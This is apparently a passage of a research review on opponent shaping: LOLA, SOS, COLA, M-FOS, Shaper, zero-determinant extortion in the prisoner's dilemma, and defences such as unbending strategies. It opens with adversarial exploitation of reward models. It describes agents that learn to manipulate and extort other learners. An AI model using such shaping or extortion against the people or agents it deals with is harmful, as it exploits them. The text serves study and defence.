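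Other differences weaken the comparison. The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, with no penalty for strange play. Developers can retrain a reward model on new human judgements while the main system learns, and the researchers agree this would help if people catch the errors quickly enough. A reward model's errors can also be less serious than losing a game of Go, which is a complete failure. The model might, for example, overrate an answer that is just too flattering. The researchers would count robustness as solved even if others could permanently trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. We cannot tell from a win rate in Go how many of a reward model's errors would be worse than that.

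Searching for weaknesses is also harder outside zero-sum games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a game in which players collect coins. An adversary trained only to lower its partner's reward collected none, which left every partner with zero and revealed nothing about their weaknesses. The paper's remedy is to allow only adversaries whose behaviour would make sense with some possible partner.

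The Go experiments therefore make it plausible that training would find a reward model's blind spots, but they don't show how much harm would follow. The researchers who made this argument put more hope in alignment methods that still work when a helper has such weaknesses than in removing every weakness, though they had not yet worked out how to build such methods.

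## Gradient learners against an agent that anticipates their updates

When a program keeps learning, unlike the frozen copies of KataGo, an opponent that can predict its updates can take advantage of them. Gradient learners are the easiest to predict, because anyone who knows a naive learner's payoffs, current policy and step size can calculate its next update exactly.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), introduced by Foerster and colleagues, starts from this calculation. A LOLA agent then computes how a change in its own policy would change the opponent's update, and accounts for that effect when choosing its own update.

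### How LOLA works

Suppose two players have one parameter each, θ₁ and θ₂, and long-run payoffs *V*₁ and *V*₂ that each depend on both parameters. A naive first player follows only the slope of *V*₁ with respect to θ₁.

LOLA first predicts the step that a naive second player would take:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂.

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that LOLA assumes for its opponent. LOLA then tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), instead of the payoff it gets now. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation around the current point) gives

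*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂.

The added product is what the opponent's step will do to the first player's payoff. Both of its factors depend on θ₁, so its slope in θ₁ has two parts. Together with the ordinary slope, that makes three terms:

- the *naive slope*, ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁;
- the *prediction term*, Δθ₂ · ∂²*V*₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂, which adjusts for where the opponent will be after its step;
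- the *shaping term*, η · ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂, which is how much a change in θ₁ would alter the opponent's step, multiplied by what that is worth to the first player.

Foerster and colleagues left out the prediction term to concentrate on shaping. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues restored it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). They also gave the name LookAhead to a method that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. LookAhead uses the naive slope and the prediction term but no shaping term, so a LookAhead player prepares for the opponent's next step without trying to change it.

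The prisoner's dilemma shows what the shaping term does. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one player defects. If neither player has any memory, the slope of the opponent's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1 whatever the first player does. The first player therefore can't change the opponent's next step, so the shaping term is zero and LOLA learns to defect like an ordinary gradient learner.

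Now let the first player cooperate with probability *r* if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and always defect otherwise. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the long-run payoffs are

*V*₁ = 1 − *rq* + 3*q* and *V*₂ = 1 − *q* + 3*rq*.

The slope of the opponent's payoff in *q* is 3*r* − 1, so a naive opponent learns to cooperate once *r* is above one third. But a naive first player would never raise *r* that far. Its slope in *r* is −*q*, because rewarding cooperation lowers its immediate payoff and it ignores any effect on what the opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues' version of LOLA adds the shaping term 3η(3 − *r*). With η = 0.5, the total slope is 4.5 − 1.5*r* − *q*, which is always at least 2. The player therefore raises *r* to 1, which amounts to tit-for-tat, and the opponent learns to cooperate.

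The result depends on the look-ahead rate η. With η = 0.1, the total slope is 0.9 − 0.3*r* − *q*. This turns negative once the opponent nearly always cooperates, so the player begins to cut the reward again.

### What LOLA achieved in the prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −2, while a player who defected alone got 0 and the other got −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for naive pairs.

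Those agents calculated their gradients exactly. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs did somewhat worse, averaging −1.17, while naive pairs still averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents learned to cooperate and reciprocate because doing so raised their own payoffs, not because anyone had programmed them to value either.

LOLA also helped in matching pennies, where naive learners can cycle forever without settling on a strategy. Pairs of LOLA agents settled on fifty-fifty play in 98.8% of cases, while naive pairs never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that favoring one side would increase its reward at first but leave it vulnerable to the opponent's next update.

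In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Although the naive learner did worse than LOLA, it did much better than it would have against another naive learner.

Foerster and colleagues then ran a round-robin tournament with LOLA and older learning algorithms, including Bowling and Veloso's. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

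Another agent might exploit LOLA by anticipating its updates, as LOLA does to naive learners. A second-order version of LOLA tries this by assuming that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA and predicting that opponent's next step. Against ordinary LOLA it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that a second copy of ordinary LOLA would have earned, so in this game, at least, an agent facing LOLA had no reason to switch to the second-order version.

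This evidence is encouraging but fairly narrow, because the test covered one game and the exploiter used only local gradients. Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary with a broader search method might find a way to exploit LOLA. LOLA also looks only one update ahead, so agents that plan over many updates may be able to exploit it.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues found a simple game in which LOLA makes both players worse off. Two people ride a tandem bicycle but face opposite directions. They pedal with forces *x* and *y*, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly only if one rider pedals forwards about as hard as the other pedals backwards, but both find it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they want to make as small as possible, are

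*L*₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and *L*₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

The riders' total force is *s* = *x* + *y*. The slope of each rider's loss with respect to their own force is 2(*s* − 1), so two naive learners with a step size of 0.1 each change their force by −0.2(*s* − 1) per update. Together, these changes close 40% of the gap between *s* and 1, and the learners converge to *s* = 1. Their losses there are 1 − 2*x* and 1 − 2*y*, which add up to zero. If the riders started with equal forces, each loss is 0.

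A LookAhead rider expects a naive partner to move by −0.2(*s* − 1) and treats that step as given. This reduces the slope of the rider's loss from 2(*s* − 1) to 1.6(*s* − 1). The slope is still zero at *s* = 1, so a LookAhead rider and a naive rider also stop there.

LOLA changes the resting point. In Letcher and colleagues' version, which keeps the prediction term, the first rider minimises

*s*² − 2*x* + 2*s* · (−0.2)(*s* − 1) = 0.6*s*² + 0.4*s* − 2*x*,

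and the slope in *x* is 1.2*s* − 1.6. At *s* = 1 this is −0.4, so the LOLA rider pedals harder. The rider has calculated that a naive partner will respond by easing off.

That calculation is right against a naive partner. In each update, the LOLA rider changes *x* by 0.16 − 0.12*s* and the naive rider changes *y* by 0.2 − 0.2*s*. These changes cancel at *s* = 1.125, so the sum stays there while *x* rises by 0.025 per update and *y* falls by 0.025. The LOLA rider's loss then falls by 0.05 per update and the naive rider's grows by 0.05, without limit.

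The naive rider follows its rule correctly throughout. Each of its steps lowers its loss by about 0.006, but the LOLA rider's step raises that loss by about 0.056. The guarantee that learners will settle down in this game assumes that they are all naive and use the same step size, below 0.5, so one rider with a different learning rule is enough to break it.

The growth is endless partly because this game puts no limit on how hard anyone can pedal. In a game with bounded payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the loss could not grow forever.

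If both riders use LOLA, each wrongly expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. They stop at *s* = 4/3, where the slope 1.2*s* − 1.6 is zero. From an equal start, each has a loss of (4/3)² − 4/3 = 4/9, which was also the average in the researchers' 300 runs. Smaller steps reduce the loss, to only about 0.02 each at a step size of 0.01, but learning then takes roughly ten times as long.

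### The choice of learning rule as a game

Before any of this learning starts, someone has to choose each player's learning rule, and that choice is itself a game. Here are the results of the possible pairings in the two games:

| Learning rules | Prisoner's dilemma: payoffs per round | Tandem game: losses from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 and −1.99 | 0 and 0 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 and −1.54 | Falls by 0.05 and grows by 0.05 per update |
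| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 and −1.04 | 4/9 and 4/9 |

In both games, a player does better with LOLA whichever rule the other uses, though in the tandem game this holds after the first few updates. If both players switch from naive learning to LOLA, they end up better off in the prisoner's dilemma but worse off in the tandem game. Choosing a learning rule in the tandem game is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, with LOLA as defection. Both riders would benefit from an agreement to learn naively, but each would gain by breaking it.

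Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves a more general result about such choices for "uncoupled" learning rules, which use a player's own payoffs and everyone's past actions but not the other players' payoffs. If everyone follows them, some uncoupled rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has one in which nobody randomises. But none of these convergent rules is a best response to itself in every game. In some games, a player whose opponent follows such a rule can do better by teaching the opponent than by learning.

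One of Schipper's examples is a simplified market in which two firms choose how much to produce. Rowena's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena always earns more in a single round by producing a medium amount. Colin's best reply is to produce a medium amount too, so if both firms learn, they each get 13. But if Rowena produces a lot in every round, Colin, who cannot see Rowena's profits, cannot tell this market from one where high output is best for Rowena. Colin's learning rule would have to settle on producing little in that market, so it must do the same here. Rowena then gets 15 and Colin gets 7.

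Schipper also proves that a teacher can secure, on average over games, at least what it would get by committing to one action in advance and letting the opponent respond. The problem remains even among games with two players and two actions each. It disappears in games where both players can find their best action from their own payoffs alone, and in games where one outcome is best for everybody.

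One objection is that people use learning rules because they can't work out the best way to play, so they are unlikely to work out the best way to learn. Schipper takes this seriously, but points to laboratory experiments in which some people taught their opponents. The objection seems weaker for software, since a company can test several learning rules in simulation before choosing one.

Players who use the same learning rule can still compete over its settings. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) considers two firms whose pricing programs both follow the gradient towards a low price. In one example, a firm's gradient towards the low price is twice as steep when its rival charges the low price as when its rival charges the high one. A firm whose program learns quickly therefore makes its rival cut prices sooner, and the fastest learning rate is not always the most profitable. *Learning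 in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) points out that LOLA's look-ahead rate need not equal the opponent's actual learning rate, so someone has to choose that setting too.

Recent tournaments suggest that no single learning rule is best in every game. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, entered naive learners, several shapers and a version of LOLA that has to estimate its opponent's policy. This version of LOLA came second of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, sixth of seven in matching pennies and fourth of seven in Chicken, where the naive learner came second. Two of the shapers in Chicken had learned to drive straight on, and they had the lowest scores when each played a copy of itself.

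### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues wanted to keep LOLA's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without its arrogance in the tandem game. To do this, they needed to specify where learning should end up.

A fixed point is a set of parameters at which every player's naive slope is zero, so naive learners would stay there. It is stable if, after any small displacement, the players' naive steps do not carry them further away. Formally, the Hessian, the matrix of how each player's slope changes with each parameter, is positive semi-definite. In the tandem game, every pair of forces with *s* = 1 is a stable fixed point.

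They preferred this to Nash equilibrium because gradient learners should not settle at every equilibrium. Suppose both players have the loss *xy*. At *x* = *y* = 0 neither can improve alone, so this point is a Nash equilibrium. But it is an unstable fixed point, because if one player moves up and the other moves down, both losses fall and keep falling the further the players go.

LOLA can leave a stable fixed point because its shaping term need not be zero there. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) therefore follows LookAhead and adds only a fraction *p* of the shaping term. At every update it calculates two upper limits on *p* and uses the smaller:

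- If the shaping term pulls against LookAhead's direction, *p* must be small enough that shaping cancels at most a set share of LookAhead's step, such as half.
- If the players' naive slopes, taken together, have a length below a set threshold, *p* can be at most the square of that length.

The second limit shrinks the shaping term toward zero as the players approach a fixed point. Far from a fixed point, SOS can use the whole term and behave exactly like LOLA.

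In the tandem game, LOLA stops at *s* = 4/3, where LookAhead's slope of about 0.53 and the shaping term of about −0.53 cancel. SOS is set to let the shaping term cancel at most half of LookAhead's slope, so a slope of about 0.27 remains. Both riders therefore ease off, and *s* falls back towards 1. In 300 runs, SOS pairs reached an average loss of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did about as well as LOLA pairs and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while LookAhead pairs mostly defected.

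Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. They also proved that if SOS with small steps converges, it converges to a fixed point, and that from a random start it almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points that push learners away in at least one direction. The convergence proof assumes smooth losses and an invertible Hessian. The tandem game's Hessian is not invertible, because its fixed points form a line, so the theorem does not strictly cover the game that motivated it. The evidence for that game comes from the runs and from direct calculation.

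For safety, the more important condition is that every player runs SOS. Suppose one rider uses SOS, with both settings at 0.5 as in the experiment, and the other uses LOLA. By the same arithmetic as before, *s* settles at 1.2. The SOS rider applies only a third of the shaping term there, so *y* falls by 0.016 per update while the LOLA rider's *x* rises by the same amount. The SOS rider's loss grows by 0.032 per update, more slowly than the naive rider's 0.05 but still without limit.

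An SOS rider with a naive partner settles at *s* = 1, so it forgoes the gains LOLA would have made. Forgoing them makes SOS safe to pair with itself, but it also gives each rider a reason to switch back to LOLA, which gains steadily against SOS and does better than SOS against another LOLA. SOS therefore fixes the learning rule, but the riders still face a dilemma over which rule to choose.

### Why accurate predictions do not cure arrogance

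LOLA has trouble in the tandem game, plausibly because each LOLA agent predicts its opponent's step as if the opponent were a naive learner, when it is another LOLA agent. If so, better predictions might solve the problem.

One could build an agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA, then an agent that expects that agent, and so on, but this sequence does not always converge. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that in the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, each new level overshoots more than the last. Starting at *s* = 1, a naive rider would change its force by 0, a LOLA rider by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order rider by 28. At low look-ahead rates such as 0.1, the sequence does converge.

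Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the ladder. It looks directly for two update rules, *f*₁ and *f*₂, such that each is the right LOLA-style response to the other. For the first player, with loss *L*₁ and look-ahead rate α, the condition is

*f*₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α · ∂/∂θ₁ *L*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

and the second player's condition is the mirror image. COLA represents both rules as neural networks and trains them to make the difference between the two sides as small as possible.

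COLA did well in several games, particularly at high look-ahead rates. In one, a proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and a responder can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the equal split. In Chicken, COLA pairs learned to swerve, as did LOLA pairs that calculated the payoff after the predicted step exactly. Pairs using SOS or LOLA with the Taylor expansion crashed. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA pairs came close to the best joint payoff with a noisier form of tit-for-tat, but at low look-ahead rates pairs using any of the methods defected.

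But Willi and colleagues proved that consistent update rules can still move players away from stable fixed points, so COLA does not eliminate the arrogance. An appendix to *COLA* derives such rules for the tandem game. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, each rider changes their force by about 0.171 − 0.146*s* per update under one solution, where *s* is the riders' combined force. At *s* = 1 this is about 0.025 instead of zero, so both riders pedal harder. They come to rest at *s* ≈ 1.171 and lose 0.2 each, which is less than half of what two LOLA riders lose. Two naive riders would have lost nothing.

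The −0.146 means that a consistent rider who pushes a little harder correctly expects the other to ease off by about 0.146 of the extra force. This makes pushing worthwhile even at *s* = 1, where the naive slope is zero. The other rider reasons the same way, so both push. The temptation comes from being able to influence the other rider, though mistaken predictions make the outcome worse.

COLA also does not correct a smaller mistake. Letcher and colleagues point out that LOLA treats the opponent's step as if it already responded to the update LOLA is about to make. But both players update at the same time, so the response comes one step later.

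Consistency is also a property of a pair of rules, so it does not guarantee anything against other opponents. If a rider using the consistent rule meets a naive partner, they settle at *s* ≈ 1.072 and the naive rider's loss grows by about 0.029 per update. Against naive learners, ordinary LOLA is the rule that models its opponent correctly.

COLA has one advantage in stability. In a zero-sum game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS both spiral away from the fixed point at the origin when the look-ahead rate is above 1, while consistent rules of a simple linear form converge at any look-ahead rate. The SOS theorem's condition that steps be "small enough" therefore matters in practice.

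### What a shaper needs to know

To calculate the shaping term, LOLA needs the opponent's gradient and how that gradient would change, which requires knowing the opponent's parameters and payoffs. It must also assume a learning rule and a step size for the opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists needing to know the learning rule among LOLA's main limitations, along with noisy estimates of the second derivatives. A developer might hope to protect a naive learner by keeping its parameters secret.

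This offers only partial protection. Foerster and colleagues also built a version of LOLA that watches the opponent's actions, fits a model of its policy and uses the model's parameters in place of the real ones. They tested it in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Pairs of naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. Pairs that used fitted models did so about 60% of the time, so LOLA still worked with estimated parameters but lost much of its benefit.

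Part of the difficulty is that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues took two neural networks that played the prisoner's dilemma identically but had different weights. A single LOLA update turned them into very different policies. An agent that knows only its opponent's behaviour cannot tell which set of weights to assume, so LOLA's update is not well defined in that case.

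The same sensitivity affects agents with full access. LOLA reliably learned tit-for-tat when each policy was a simple table of probabilities, but with neural networks it often ended in constant defection. When Zhao and colleagues expressed the table's parameters in different coordinates, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. So the good results of 2018 depended on how the researchers represented the policies, as well as on the learning rule.

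Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits how far an update may change a policy's behaviour, however much its parameters change. It assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. The ideal version gives the same result for any two sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour. It is usually impossible to calculate, but approximations to it reached reciprocal cooperation much more reliably than LOLA, including with fitted models of the opponent. They need extra computation, since each update usually requires many simulated games.

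Lee and colleagues have since built a shaper that, once in use, doesn't use its opponent's parameters, policy or payoffs. They trained a neural network to serve as the update rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes the moves and the agent's own rewards as input and adjusts the agent's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both players initially cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. The shaper's reward per round had doubled and the naive learner's had halved.

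A further test suggests that the changes in the shaper's policy, not just its final policy, caused this. When the researchers replayed the matches with the shaper fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. A copy of the shaper fared much better against it than the naive learner did, since the two ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds.

Secrecy would not have helped that naive learner, although the shaper had already practised against naive learners in training. It is unclear how far this extends beyond small games. In the Coin Game, the learned rule was almost identical to an ordinary gradient method and showed no sign of shaping. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because the rule in that game could only rescale an ordinary gradient step.

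## Extortion by agents that plan over many of an opponent's updates

Lee and colleagues' shaper had to train before it could exploit a naive learner, but a fixed strategy that remembers only the last round can also exploit one. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player using such a strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can decide in advance how the two players will divide any gains over mutual defection. The other player can change the size of the gains but not how they are divided.

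Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies. They wrote the players' long-run payoffs in terms of a determinant, which is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. One column of the table depends only on the first player's strategy. The first player can choose that column so that the determinant is zero, which forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

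### Fixing the division of gains

This example again uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Regardless of its own last move, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and always defects if the opponent defected.

Over a long game, if the opponent cooperates in a share *y* of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6*y*. By the earlier payoff formula, the extortioner gets 1 − 0.6*y* + 3*y* = 1 + 2.4*y*, and the opponent gets 1 − *y* + 1.8*y* = 1 + 0.8*y*.

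The extortioner's surplus over 1 is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever *y* is. The opponent can't change this ratio by randomising, remembering more rounds or changing strategy quickly, because only its overall rate of cooperation matters. If it always cooperates, the extortioner gets 3.4 and the opponent gets 1.8.

A naive learner will end up doing this because the slope of its payoff in *y* is always 0.8, so every update makes it more cooperative. Each update also raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much as the learner's. The table shows the effect of increasing the extortion factor, Press and Dyson's term for the multiple of the opponent's surplus that the extortioner demands. The last column assumes that the learner starts at 0.5 and takes steps of 0.01.

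| Extortion factor | Chance of answering cooperation with cooperation | Extortioner's payoff against a full cooperator | Cooperator's payoff | Updates until the learner fully cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 3.58 | 1.26 | 194 |
| No limit | 0.33 | approaches 3.67 | approaches 1 | never |

Harsher extortion eventually gives the extorting agent a higher reward, but the learner takes longer to learn to cooperate. In the limit of harshness, the learner gains nothing by cooperating, so it has no incentive to start.

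Press and Dyson also tried a learner that adjusts four probabilities, one for each outcome of the last round. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. In every run the learner reached full cooperation, which gave it a score of 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

The three-to-one division in the example is guaranteed whatever the opponent does, but the extortioner gets the payoff of 3.4 only if the opponent learns to cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, it gets 1.

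A different zero-determinant strategy fixes the opponent's payoff. If a player cooperates with probability 2/3 after cooperation and 1/3 after defection, the opponent averages 2 points whatever it does. Press and Dyson point out that a player could switch slowly between such strategies to reward any behaviour it chose, such as some pattern in the opponent's last 1,000 moves.

### Learning to extort

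Press and Dyson found extortion by algebra. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built an agent, M-FOS, that found it by trial and error. LOLA calculates the effect of one predicted update, but M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game of its own, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game has three parts:

1. The two agents play a whole episode of the ordinary game with their current policies.
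2. The opponent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.
3. M-FOS looks at the policies both agents used in that episode and chooses its own next policy.

After 100 steps the meta-game starts again with a new opponent. M-FOS trains to maximise its total payoff over all the steps, so it can accept early losses that make the opponent more profitable later. It doesn't need the opponent's gradients, payoffs or learning rule. In the small games it used the opponent's current policy, but in the Coin Game it worked only from past play.

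In the prisoner's dilemma Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection:

| Opponent | M-FOS's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner ended up below its security level of −2. A fixed extortioner cannot push a learner that low for long, because the learner would do better by defecting and would drift towards defection. M-FOS exploits how slowly this happens. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner is fairly cooperative, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, so the learner keeps shifting back and forth. Chang and Kaelbling's player used a similar trick in matching pennies.

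Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent without this weakness. It saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated a nearly perfect reply. Against this opponent, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and still earned −0.71.

The result against LOLA matters because second-order LOLA had gained nothing by trying to exploit LOLA. But the result depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two training methods and reported the better score for each opponent. With a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the best, M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02. Testing LOLA only against the PPO version would have made it look safe.

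The agent that planned further ahead did not always win. In a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 points in a crash, LOLA tends to drive straight after its first update. When M-FOS started from a random policy, it mostly gave way and scored −0.94, while LOLA scored 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. The agent that commits first seems to get much of the advantage in this game.

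To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first trained the agent against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, because training two M-FOS agents together from the start is unstable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes another way to get cooperation. When M-FOS was trained to maximise the average payoff of both players instead of its own, it brought every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation. Its influence over other learners was no weaker, so the outcome depended on the objective its designers gave it.

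### Shaper and larger games

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies between episodes and another to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Shaper, an agent that does both with a single network. Shaper's memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new opponent arrives.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two things the memory has to hold, history and context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which a player needs to reward or punish recent moves. Context is what happened across earlier episodes, which shows how the opponent changes with each update.

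In a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds, Shaper earned −0.1 per round and the naive learner −2.8. The worst possible payoff is −3, so in nearly every round the learner cooperated and Shaper defected. In the same test, M-FOS earned −0.6 and its opponent −2.3.

To test whether context mattered, Khan and colleagues had the opponent stop learning after two episodes, which had not happened in training. The opponent could then no longer be shaped, so the best plan was to exploit its final policy. Shaper adapted to the change and earned −0.8 to the opponent's −2.0, while a version without context earned −1.25. Freezing a learner partway through is therefore a poor defence if a shaper has already shaped it to cooperate.

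The larger tests used grid games. In one of them, the Coin Game, Shaper exploited naive learners, scoring 4.63 points per episode to their −3.35, but Khan and colleagues came to doubt that the game was a good test. An experienced agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches one, which stops the beginner from learning. The positions of players and coins also often show who has just defected, so an agent with almost no memory did about as well as Shaper.

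They preferred a game called "IPD in the Matrix". Each player sees only part of the grid and collects "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs based on the mix of coins they hold. Pairs of naive learners earned about 5.6 each per episode. When Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.4 and the naive learner earned 21.5.

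Here Shaper shaped the learner without much extortion. It picked up most of the coins early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left the learner with "cooperate" coins and rewarded it for using them. Shaper was trained only for its own payoff but made its opponent almost four times better off, which is a good reason not to assume that every shaper will harm the agents it shapes. In the simpler prisoner's dilemma, however, Shaper took nearly everything.

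### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested Shaper in groups of three to five players. With three players, Shaper exploited the naive learners in all four games tested. With four or five, its advantage over ordinary learning tended to shrink.

This is probably difficult partly because a player has only one move per round, so it can't reward one learner while punishing another. In Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose a lone shaper cooperates only after rounds in which all the learners cooperated. A learner then gains by cooperating only if the chance that all the other learners cooperate is above 50%. In a group of three, the one other learner must cooperate more than 50% of the time. In a group of five, each of the three others must do so more than 79% of the time,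 which is unlikely at the start of training.

The effect of adding more shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. Beyond that, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the total fell. In Snowdrift, where one person has to shovel a road that everyone uses, extra shapers raised the total because they could in effect agree on which learner would do the work. In games that needed a majority to cooperate, more shapers generally did not help.

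### Opponents that refuse unequal gains

Extortion works on a learner that cares only about its own payoff and treats the extortioner as fixed. Press and Dyson saw that if the player thinks the extortioner might change its strategy, the game becomes an ultimatum game, like the $10 division in the COLA tests, where rejecting an unfair offer lowers both players' payoffs.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable. Against a strategy they call "unbending", an extortioner's own payoff falls whenever it raises its extortion factor. One example is a generous version of tit-for-tat that always returns cooperation and forgives defection a quarter of the time. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the results are:

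| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Unbending player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.09 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will therefore lower it to 1, and each player will get 3. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu proved similar results for learners that can use any strategy based on the opponent's last move. Some unbending strategies lead every such learner to cooperate, but others can leave a learner stuck always defecting, depending on where it starts.

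Refusing to give in can lower a player's payoff. If the extortioner stays at a factor of 3, the unbending player gets 1.36, whereas giving in would have brought 1.8. Against an opponent that always defects, the generous strategy earns 0.75, which is below the security level of 1. So this defence depends on how the opponent learns. A player that stays fixed shapes one that adapts, but Chen and Fu found in simulations that when both adapt, unbending players could still bring about fair outcomes, even when they learned quickly, provided they stayed partly unbending.

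Another repair is to change what the learner tries to maximise. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) describes a learner that raises the total payoff when the players are doing about equally well and reduces the difference when they are not. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs. When one of them switched to the new rule, they reached it in most runs. Such a learner would probably resist a fixed extortioner too, since the only equal outcome that the extortioner allows is mutual defection. But it would then give up the 0.8 points that a selfish learner gains by cooperating with the extortioner, and it needs to know the other player's payoff.

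Extortion also does badly when strategies spread by success within a single population, because extortioners end up defecting against each other when they meet. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies come to dominate instead. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that unbending players make cooperation more resilient when players interact mainly with their neighbours. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then don't have to play each other.

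### People against extortionate programs

People often refuse to be extorted. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, without being told what kind of opponent they had. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones, although they could gain a similar amount of money by cooperating with either.

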